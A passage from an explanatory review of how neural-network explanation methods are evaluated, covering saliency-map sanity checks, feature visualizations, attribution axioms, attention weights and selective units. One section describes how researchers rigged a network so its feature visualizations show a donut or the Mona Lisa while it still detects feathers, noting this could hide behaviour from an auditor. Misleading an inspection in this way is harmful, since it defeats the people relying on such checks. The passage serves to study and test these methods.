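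The more recent numbers are flat too. Across the six conferences that Moshkovitz and colleagues analyzed, from ICML 2023 to ICLR 2025, the share ranged from 8.6% to 11.4% with no clear direction. The 20% figure for 2020 and the 11% figure from a few years later come from different conferences and different kinds of papers, so they don't show that the share has halved. The 19% at CVPR and ACL in 2025 is close to the earlier level, but those samples were small. The safest reading is that years of criticism have not produced a visible increase.

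Claims about the trend often rest on old counts that later papers describe in different ways. A much-cited figure of 5% comes from a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada. Keane and colleagues cite it as the share of papers that evaluated interpretability, and Nauta and colleagues as the share that evaluated their method and quantified its relevance. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, gives what appears to be the same figure as the share of 381 papers that focused on a deeper evaluation. None of these descriptions refers specifically to tests on people, so the figure is not evidence that researchers still do too few of them, though Stefanowski is probably right that they do.

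### What practitioners do

People who use explanations at work may test them without publishing anything, so a count of papers can miss those tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, asking how they had checked whether the explanations in a recent project were correct. Respondents could choose several answers.

The most common check was to compare the explanations with expert knowledge, which 44.1% had done. Another 38.2% had run sanity checks suited to their problem, and 35.3% had used a quantitative metric. Only four people (11.8%) had run a user study. Eight people (23.5%) had not evaluated correctness. Five of them expected the explanations to be correct because those matched what they already believed, and the other three weren't sure.

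Having only four user studies is less of a problem than it seems. The question was about correctness, and if Jacovi and Goldberg are right, asking people is a poor way to find out whether an explanation is faithful. Many respondents also made explanations for other machine learning specialists, who may not have seen the need for a formal study. But Jacovi and Goldberg's argument makes the most popular answer, agreement with an expert, more worrying, since such agreement shows only that an explanation is plausible. The five respondents who trusted explanations because the explanations matched their expectations were relying on the kind of intuition that Leavitt and Morcos had warned about.

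About half of the respondents (52.9%) chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% because it was popular. Only 29.4% mentioned that rigorous research supported it. The sample is small, and about 71% of the respondents worked at universities, so it may not represent engineers in industry. But if people choose methods mainly because other people use them, a method can become widely used before anyone has tested whether it helps.

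## Why is it not enough to look at the explanations?

A third of the method papers that Nauta and colleagues read offered no evidence beyond a few convincing examples. Such examples are easy to find even for a useless method. Suppose a program ignores the classifier and highlights a random patch of each animal photograph, hitting the animal one time in five. A researcher who tries it on 50 photographs will get about ten sensible-looking heatmaps, enough for a paper. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* points out that such cherry-picking can be unintentional. The researcher may believe that the other 40 heatmaps reveal mistakes by the classifier.

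Expectations also affect what people see in a single heatmap. Someone who thinks the classifier recognizes cats by their ears will take a bright area around the head as confirmation, and so will someone who thinks it relies on the whiskers.

Leavitt and Morcos noted that gradient-based methods naturally emphasize edges, and that edges also attract human attention. The outline of a cat therefore looks like a reasonable explanation for the label "cat", whether or not the network used the outline.

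### Replacing the network with a random one

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and keeping the photograph the same. The weights are the strengths of the network's connections, and they hold everything it learns in training. If a method produces the same heatmap after this change, the heatmap can't be showing what the network learned.

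The team randomized the layer closest to the output and recomputed the heatmap, then also randomized the layer below, and continued until no trained weights were left. They also tried randomizing one layer at a time while keeping the others. They used Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or items of clothing.

One of their measures of similarity was the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from brightest to darkest. For n pixels without ties,

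ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's ranks in the two maps. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. Take a tiny image of five pixels with ranks 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 before randomization and 4, 5, 3, 2, 1 after it. Two pixels have each moved by one rank, so Σdᵢ² = 2 and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9.

This map hardly depends on the weights. A researcher could have produced almost the same one without training the network.

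Some methods also give each pixel a sign, positive if the pixel counts toward the label and negative if it counts against it. Suppose the five pixels score 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 with the trained network and −5, 4, 3, −2, 1 with the random one. A heatmap that shows only the size of each score looks the same for both networks. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 1 when the signs are ignored and −0.1 when they are included.

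Adebayo and colleagues calculated correlations both ways, and for two of the methods the choice made a large difference.

| Method | How it computes the map | With random weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the score | The map changed | Passed |
| GradCAM | Weights the signals in the last convolutional layer by their effect on the score | The map changed | Passed |
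| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network | The map stayed almost the same | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | The map stayed almost the same | Failed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | The map looked similar, but the signs changed | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | The map looked similar, but the signs changed | Mixed |

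The integrated gradients map still showed the shape of a bird after the team had randomized several blocks of layers. Anyone who judged the map by eye would have missed that the signed correlation had dropped to zero almost as soon as the team randomized the top layers.

The failure of guided backpropagation could matter in practice. The team applied it to a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays, then to the same network with completely random weights, and the two maps looked almost identical. A radiologist who saw only the second map could not have told that the network had learned nothing.

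### Shuffled labels and edge detectors

Networks with random weights are unusual, so Adebayo and colleagues also tested networks trained on wrong labels. They shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled "7". The networks memorized the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy, but did no better than guessing on new images. If a heatmap looks the same for one of these networks as for a properly trained one, it cannot explain how images relate to their correct labels.

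The gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed too but still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them. Integrated gradients and gradient × input again produced maps that clearly showed the digit, but with different signs.

As a further control, the team ran the same photographs through an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network and no training data, so its output cannot explain any network's decision. Yet its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

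Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to show why edges appear. It slides a 3 × 3 filter with weights w over a grayscale image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest to get a score l. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ, with k and m each running from −1 to 1,

where each a is 1 if the filter's result at that position was positive and 0 if it was not. So the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine positions around it are active. In a uniform area such as a clear sky, this pattern is the same everywhere, and the map is flat. At the edge of a wing the pattern changes, so the map changes as well. This happens with random weights too. The team thought that something similar might happen in deeper networks, but they did not prove it.

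Methods that multiply the gradient by the input have a simpler problem. If most of the image is black, as in pictures of handwritten digits, the product is zero everywhere except on the digit. The digit is then visible in the map even if the gradient is random.

### Disputes over the test

Few researchers dispute that an explanation of a network should depend on the network, but they disagree about whether this experiment measures that dependence well. Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped develop integrated gradients, replied in 2018 that their method passes if the signs of its attributions are kept. This is a fair defense of the method, but it does not apply to heatmaps that leave the signs out.

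Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had biased the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond mainly to the digit, and a trained network should respond to it as well. Two similar heatmaps could then both be correct, and their similarity would not show whether the method works.

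They therefore designed tasks for which they knew what a correct map should highlight. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that came from a particular list. For this pair the answer was "espresso", so the network had to ignore the baboon. With a random network, guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs. With the trained network, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso, so both methods passed.

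This refutes the strong claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It gives less support for using the method on ordinary photographs, where a user might still be unable to tell a trained network from a random one. The evidence also consists of example maps that readers compare by eye, although this is less of a problem when the correct answer is known. Yona and Greenfeld concluded, more modestly, that the test may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

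Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected that noise scores well. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh random dots each time would get a correlation near 0, which is the best result on this test. They proved a similar result for another common measure, the structural similarity index. Gradient maps tend to be speckled, so noise may account for part of their good scores.

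Binder and colleagues also pointed out that randomizing a network from the top leaves its lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either. A faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization, so the two maps will be partly alike even if the method works correctly. Strong signals also tend to stay influential after randomization. Suppose two equally large groups of inputs feed into a unit and one group is ten times as active. By the team's formula, if random weights give the stronger group a positive total contribution, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is about 3%.

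Some networks change even less. ResNets have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unaltered. When the team randomized a single layer in one of these networks, its scores for 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores. The network still behaved much as before, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

The team had started from a puzzling disagreement between two tests. They blurred the parts of each photograph that a method ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Guided backpropagation did better than the gradient methods on this test, but worse under randomization. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which five of the team's six members had helped to invent, also did better than the gradient methods when parts of the image were blurred. Tests that alter the image have their own problems, so this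 result does not settle which ranking is right. Binder and colleagues concluded that researchers should use randomization only as a yes-or-no test of whether a map depends on the weights, and not to rank methods that pass.

Their arguments about lower layers and skip connections do not explain everything Adebayo and colleagues found. In the X-ray example, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map even with no trained layers left.

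### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix these problems in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). In one version of the test, they averaged each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the maps. Gradient maps then changed less under randomization than they had without averaging, as we would expect if Binder and colleagues were right.

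Another version drops the comparison between maps. It measures how disordered a map is by its entropy ξ, which is higher when the pixel scores are spread more evenly over their range. Writing e for the original map and ê for the map from a fully random network, the result is

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e).

A faithful method should give a more disordered map when the network is random, so q should be positive. A program that draws random dots no longer gets a perfect score, because its maps are equally disordered whether or not the network is random, and q is about 0. But the entropy depends only on how often each value occurs in the map, not where. If randomizing the network moved the highlighting from a cat's ears to the rug and changed nothing else, q would be 0 even though the explanation was completely different.

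The new version changed the rankings considerably. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now ranked above the plain gradient. No method was best across all the networks and datasets, and in some cases random scores ranked above established methods. The team also measured the reliability of the tests on a scale where 1 is perfect. The entropy version scored between 0.55 and 0.74 and beat the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, often narrowly.

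Hedström and colleagues found that the explanations from every method they tried changed at least somewhat under randomization, so every method passed when the test was scored yes or no. Adebayo and colleagues had described the guided backpropagation maps as unchanged. Both findings can be right if the maps changed measurably but too little to see. A yes-or-no test therefore needs a threshold for how much change counts, and researchers have not agreed on one.

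### How researchers use the test now

Researchers still use randomization widely. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes versions that randomize the whole network, single layers, or successive layers starting from the top or the bottom. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports results for both directions. Its maps lost their structure as soon as one layer was randomized.

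The choice of similarity measure can still decide the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with built-in heatmaps. After full randomization, the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals, which by itself would suggest a clear failure. However, the rank correlation was negative, and the most important tenth of the image overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight.

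*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the test well. Its maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, which would suggest that they don't depend on the network, so the researchers compared maps from trained and fully random networks on 100 photographs. The maps had an average correlation of 0.278, and the regions they selected overlapped by only about 4%, which is evidence that the maps do depend on the network. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which concerns weather models, adds a useful control by comparing each map with the raw input to detect methods that merely copy it.

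Other results are harder to interpret. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one new method's explanations had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the researchers randomized three layers near the output. The researchers cited the test's known shortcomings and treated it as one diagnostic among several. Some similarity was expected because the lower layers were still trained, but a nearly perfect correlation seems too high to be explained by that alone. If researchers don't say beforehand what would count as failure, they can count a pass as evidence for their method but use the test's shortcomings to discount a failure.

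A failure is most informative when the whole network is random. If the heatmap stays the same in that case, it cannot show what training changed, at least for images of that kind. A failure is less informative when only the upper layers are random, because the network may still do part of what it was trained to do. Passing shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights somehow. A method would pass if it highlighted the rug for the trained network and a chair leg for the random one, even if the trained network relied on the cat's ears. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

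### Images that activate a unit

People tend to make a similar mistake with feature visualizations by assuming that the image that activates a unit most is typical of what the unit responds to. Leavitt and Morcos retell a counterexample from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár. If a unit detects Gaussian noise, which looks like the static on an old television, a method that searches for the unit's "optimal" input may produce a plain gray square.

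A unit that detects static may respond most strongly to a plain gray square. This can happen if its activation follows how probable an image is as a sample of noise. Each pixel varies around gray, so the most probable image is entirely gray. With so many pixels varying, though, practically no real static looks like it. A researcher who saw only the gray square might conclude that the unit detects blank surfaces.

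Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone can deliberately make a unit's feature visualization differ from what the unit responds to in photographs. They took a network with a unit for feathers and added a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images produced during feature visualization. The circuit passes on the feather unit's signal if the input is a photograph, and a donut unit's signal otherwise. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a donut.

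The team did this for the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the visualizations show any pattern, including the Mona Lisa. They also found a method that doesn't need the detector. In a different network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly identical visualizations without changing the accuracy.

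A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues did not know whether this would ever be realistic, and they mainly wanted to prove that a unit's visualization can fail to reflect its normal behavior. The tricks are not evidence that this happens in ordinary networks, so the team tested an ordinary network too.

If a visualization of "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. The researchers measured this similarity in each layer of Inception-V1. They scored it 1 if the visualization resembled photographs of its own class as much as those photographs resembled one another, and 0 if it resembled them no more than photographs of other classes did. The similarity was roughly 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

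Some difference in the early layers may be harmless, because a visualization could have unnatural textures and still show the right object. A difference in the middle layers is more troubling, because those layers supposedly respond to parts of objects. But the experiment covered only visualizations of last-layer units in one network, and newer visualization methods might do better.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that part of the problem would remain even if feature visualizations were perfect. A perfect visualization shows only which image produces a unit's highest response, or its lowest if the researcher searches for that too. Two units could therefore have identical visualizations even if one responded strongly to half of all photographs and the other to almost none. They showed that, for neural networks in general, knowing these extremes cannot guarantee a better prediction of a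 unit's response to a new image than guessing the midpoint between them. A guarantee requires strong prior knowledge about the unit, such as that its response is constant.

This result concerns guarantees, so it doesn't mean that visualizations usually mislead. Trained units may behave more regularly than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using visualizations to explore and form hypotheses, and other methods to confirm them.

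### Sentences that activate a unit

Researchers can avoid artificial images by collecting real inputs that strongly activate a unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can also mislead. They looked at the ten sentences in a dataset that most activated a given neuron in BERT, a 2018 language model.

Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. Someone who looked only at these might have concluded that the neuron responds to songs. In Wikipedia sentences, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. In novels, the top sentences described people taking out things like a document or a walkie-talkie. The team found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the study's four datasets.

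The study included two controls that many papers lack. Annotators looked for patterns in the top sentences for individual neurons and for random mixtures of neurons, and in sentences chosen at random, without knowing whether a set was random. Both annotators of a set found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), 27 of 33 random mixtures (82%), and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences (14%).

The patterns were mostly real, but they were not evidence that a neuron had a special role, since an arbitrary mixture of neurons looked just as meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest out in almost any direction are likely to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences at its outer edge differ from those at the edge of another. The results also depended on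 the annotator, since one found an average of 1.6 patterns per set and another found 0.56.

BERT did contain some more general patterns. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four datasets, though this is still far more than chance would produce. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets, and a second one was enough to rule out songs as the interpretation of neuron 221.

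## What happened when the assumptions behind the methods were tested?

An untested heatmap might still deserve some trust if its method rested on sound principles. Most methods start from a plausible idea about how networks work. Many heatmaps are based on the assumption that gradients track what a network uses. Researchers who work with text have assumed that attention weights show which words mattered, and those who study single units often assume that the units with the clearest meaning matter most. Other researchers have tested all three assumptions and found that each needed revision.

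### Do gradients track what a network uses?

The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues assume that if a network relied on a pixel, a small change to that pixel would change the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a counterexample with only one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. Suppose f is a bank's loan score and x is the applicant's income in units of £20,000. Someone who earns £40,000 has x = 2 and a score of 1. The curve is flat at that point, so the gradient is 0 and a gradient-based explanation gives income no credit. Yet income is the only thing this bank considers, and an applicant without any would have scored 0.

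Sundararajan and colleagues argued that attribution methods should satisfy certain axioms. One of them, sensitivity, involves a baseline, which is a neutral input such as a black image. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires networks that give the same output for every possible input to get the same attributions, even if their internal workings differ.

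Gradients satisfy implementation invariance but fail sensitivity, as the loan example shows. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and a similar method, DeepLIFT, use a baseline, which helps them satisfy sensitivity where curves are flat. However, they fail implementation invariance because their results can depend on how an engineer built the network.

Integrated gradients, which the team designed to satisfy both axioms, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

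IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the loan example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so income gets 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole score. The method also satisfies completeness, meaning the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they had not found an experiment that could separate a bad attribution method from a bad network or from side effects of altering the images. But their axioms do not single out one method. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. A method based on Shapley values, a cost-sharing technique from economics that also underlies SHAP, gives each input half the credit. The team conceded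 that preferring one answer to the other seemed somewhat subjective.

Implementation invariance is also open to question. It makes sense for a loan applicant, who only wants to know how the score depends on the application. But a researcher who wants to know how a network computes its answers might want different explanations for two networks that compute the same answers in different ways.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added an axiom called input invariance. If a change to the input data makes no difference to the network, it should make no difference to the heatmap either. They tested this with a trivial change to images of handwritten digits. A computer can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. Changing from one to the other adds a constant m to every image, and an engineer can cancel this by adjusting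 the bias b, a constant that each unit in the first layer adds to its weighted sum:

wᵀ(x + m) + (b − wᵀm) = wᵀx + b.

The two networks then have the same weights and give the same answer for every digit. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced identical heatmaps for both. Gradient × input did not, because any pixel stored as 0 gets a score of 0. Storing white rather than black as 0 therefore moves the scores from the digit to the background.

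Integrated gradients passed the test with a black baseline and failed with a baseline of all zeros. The black baseline also failed when the team added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a constant brightness, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps. The team used the same trick with gradient × input to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the heatmap of a digit.

These results are less damaging to integrated gradients than they look. If the researcher adds m to the baseline as well as to the images, the difference x − x′ stays the same and so does the heatmap. But users still have to choose a baseline, and the method doesn't specify which one is right.

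| Method | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Input invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Fails | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Gradient × input | Fails | Satisfies | Fails |
| LRP | Satisfies | Fails | Fails |
| Integrated gradients | Satisfies | Satisfies | Depends on the baseline |

### Do the axioms make attributions useful?

People who choose an attribution method because it satisfies the completeness axiom assume that completeness makes the method informative. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

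Attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity can be provably useless for predicting what happens when a feature changes. With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output at x minus its output at the baseline. Every curve through those two points therefore gets the same attribution, whether it is rising, falling or flat at x. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features.

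Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower a loan score. Their rule has some chance of being right about models in which the score rises, and some chance of being right about models in which it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for the least favorable models of each kind,

P(correct if rising) + P(correct if falling) ≤ 1.

A coin flip already achieves 1. The theorem requires only that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the person cares about, and that the models are flexible enough to change their behavior outside that range, as most neural networks are.

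People do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the risk of death. That conclusion may be true, but it does not follow from the values.

Real networks may behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps because the team treated each pixel as a feature, while people look at whole regions, such as ears.

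In the loan example, both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The attribution of 1 is how much the applicant's income added compared with having none, while the gradient of 0 means that a small raise would not help. A user who sees only a heatmap may not know which of these it shows. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on a question first and then, if possible, answering it by trying out changes on the model. For ten features, they calculated that about 20,000 trials would be enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a small change matters, provided the model's output can't change too steeply.

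*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a limit when features are strongly correlated, such as income and savings. Two equally accurate loan models may differ in which of the two they rely on more. A ranking that is faithful to each model must put income first for one and savings first for the other. A ranking that is stable across equally good models cannot do that, so the only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the pair unranked. A computer has checked the four-line proof. A lender who retrains a model every month could see the main reason for its decisions change even though the model's accuracy stays the same.

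### Do attention weights show which words mattered?

In networks that process text, researchers hoped to avoid these problems by reading the explanation off the network itself. An attention layer gives each word a weight αₜ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum

h = Σₜ αₜhₜ,

where hₜ is the list of numbers that represents word t inside the network. If "waste" has a weight of 0.6 in a bad film review, it seems natural to say that the network called the review negative mainly because of "waste". Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found this view throughout the literature, and one of them had presented attention as a source of interpretability himself.

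They tested it mostly on LSTMs, a type of network that reads a text word by word, with tasks such as classifying film reviews and finding diagnoses in hospital notes. First they compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, namely its gradient and the change in the output when they deleted the word. They used Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of words:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

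For film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, meaning that the two measures put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Across all tasks, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that processed each word separately, the averages rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suggested that the LSTM's averages were lower because it mixes information between words. Its numbers for "was" may also contain information about "waste", so a weight on one word can reflect the influence of another.

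Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, they moved nearly all the attention from "waste" to "was", and the network's score stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. For many texts in every dataset, they could find very different weights that produced almost the same output. The main exception was notes on patients with diabetes, probably because a few words revealed the diagnosis. They concluded that if "waste" and "was" both seem to explain the same output, a heatmap highlighting either one is misleading.

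Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights computed by a trained network with weights set by hand, separately for each text, and had not shown that any network would produce such weights. An average film review in the dataset has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that attention could provide an explanation without being the only one.

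"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed several tests of whether attention can explain a network's predictions. The simplest gave every word the same attention weight and checked whether the network performed worse. Performance hardly fell on two datasets of news articles, so attention could not have explained much there. On a diabetes classification task, the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

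"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether attention weights are arbitrary by taking them from an LSTM and building them into a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not improve the simpler model's F1 score.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
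| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an LSTM trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were better than those the simple model had learned for itself, although sometimes only slightly, so they clearly contain information about which words matter for the task. But this does not establish which words the LSTM used. A doctor's list of important words might also help the simple model, even though it would contain no information about the LSTM.

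The last row of the table comes from Wiegreffe and Pinter's repair of the original experiment. They trained a second network to copy the predictions of the first while paying attention to different words, using the loss

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b).

TVD measures how far apart the two networks' predictions are, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how much the second difference counts. The objection about weights set by hand does not apply here, because the new network is a complete one that works on all texts. On long film reviews, one such network scored 0.906, slightly better than the original's 0.902, even though its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. The weights could still be manipulated, though less easily than Jain and Wallace had suggested.

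The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Attention weights are not arbitrary, and in simple networks they agree fairly well with other measures of importance. But in LSTMs, a high weight on a word is not enough to show that the network relied on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advised caution to anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention weights.

It is still unclear how closely attention should agree with other measures. Jain and Wallace admitted that gradients are not the truth about importance either, and the loan example shows how a gradient can miss a feature that matters. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone would use attention to score input words when researchers had designed other attribution methods specifically for that purpose. The question is sensible, but those methods have the weaknesses described above.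 Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks on which attention agreed with other measures, and still rejected it as an explanation based on their experiments with people. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon.

### Do the units with the clearest meaning matter most?

The best-known example of a meaningful unit comes from OpenAI's *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). Radford and colleagues trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training used no sentiment labels, but one unit tracked whether a review was positive. A simple threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford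 and colleagues concluded that this unit contained almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested the importance of the sentiment unit by training new classifiers on all the units, on all but the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone.

| Units available to the classifier | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
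|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All but the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 91.46% |

Radford and colleagues found that a single unit in their network was nearly enough to classify reviews by sentiment. Later researchers removed that unit, and it made almost no difference. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of these did better than the sentiment unit alone. A random set of 100 has only about a 2% chance of including the sentiment unit, so a lot of information about sentiment must be in other units. The success of one unit therefore did not show that the others held little information about sentiment.

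However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the input to a separate classifier, which they then retrained. They did not switch it off while the network was writing text. Radford and colleagues had come closer to that by fixing the unit at its positive or negative extreme, and the network then wrote mostly positive or mostly negative reviews. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* cites the removal experiment as a reason to doubt that single units are responsible for clearly defined parts of a network's behavior. The experiment shows that the unit isn't needed for classifying reviews, but the network may still rely on it for writing them.

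Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in image networks. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, they compared each unit's class selectivity with the damage from ablating it. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the rank correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers.

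Ablating one unit at a time can miss the importance of units that do the same job. If a network has two redundant cat units, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both would badly hurt its ability to recognize cats. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, therefore removed more and more units, starting with the least selective. When they ranked the units of the whole network together, their results seemed to agree with those of Morcos and colleagues, but they noticed that the ranking confounded selectivity with layer. First-layer units have low selectivity because they detect general features that later units combine into classes. The test removes these units first, which deprives the selective units of their input. They concluded that removing units from several layers at once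 could not settle whether selectivity matters. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, the other cumulative ablations by Amjad and colleagues suggested that selectivity helps a little.

### Training networks without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) pointed out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units, or whether it would have done better without them. It only shows the effect of removing a unit after training, when the rest of the network may have come to depend on it.

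They decided to control selectivity during training instead. For each unit they calculated

SI = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max + ε),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favorite class, μ_−max is its average for all the other classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has an index of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

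Training adjusts a network to make its loss as small as possible. Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity of the units, μ_SI, to the usual loss for classification:

loss = −Σ_c y_c log ŷ_c − α μ_SI.

Here y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network assigns to class c. With a negative α, selective units increase the loss, so the network learns to avoid them, while a positive α leads it to learn more of them. The output layer was exempt because its units have to be selective for the network to classify its inputs.

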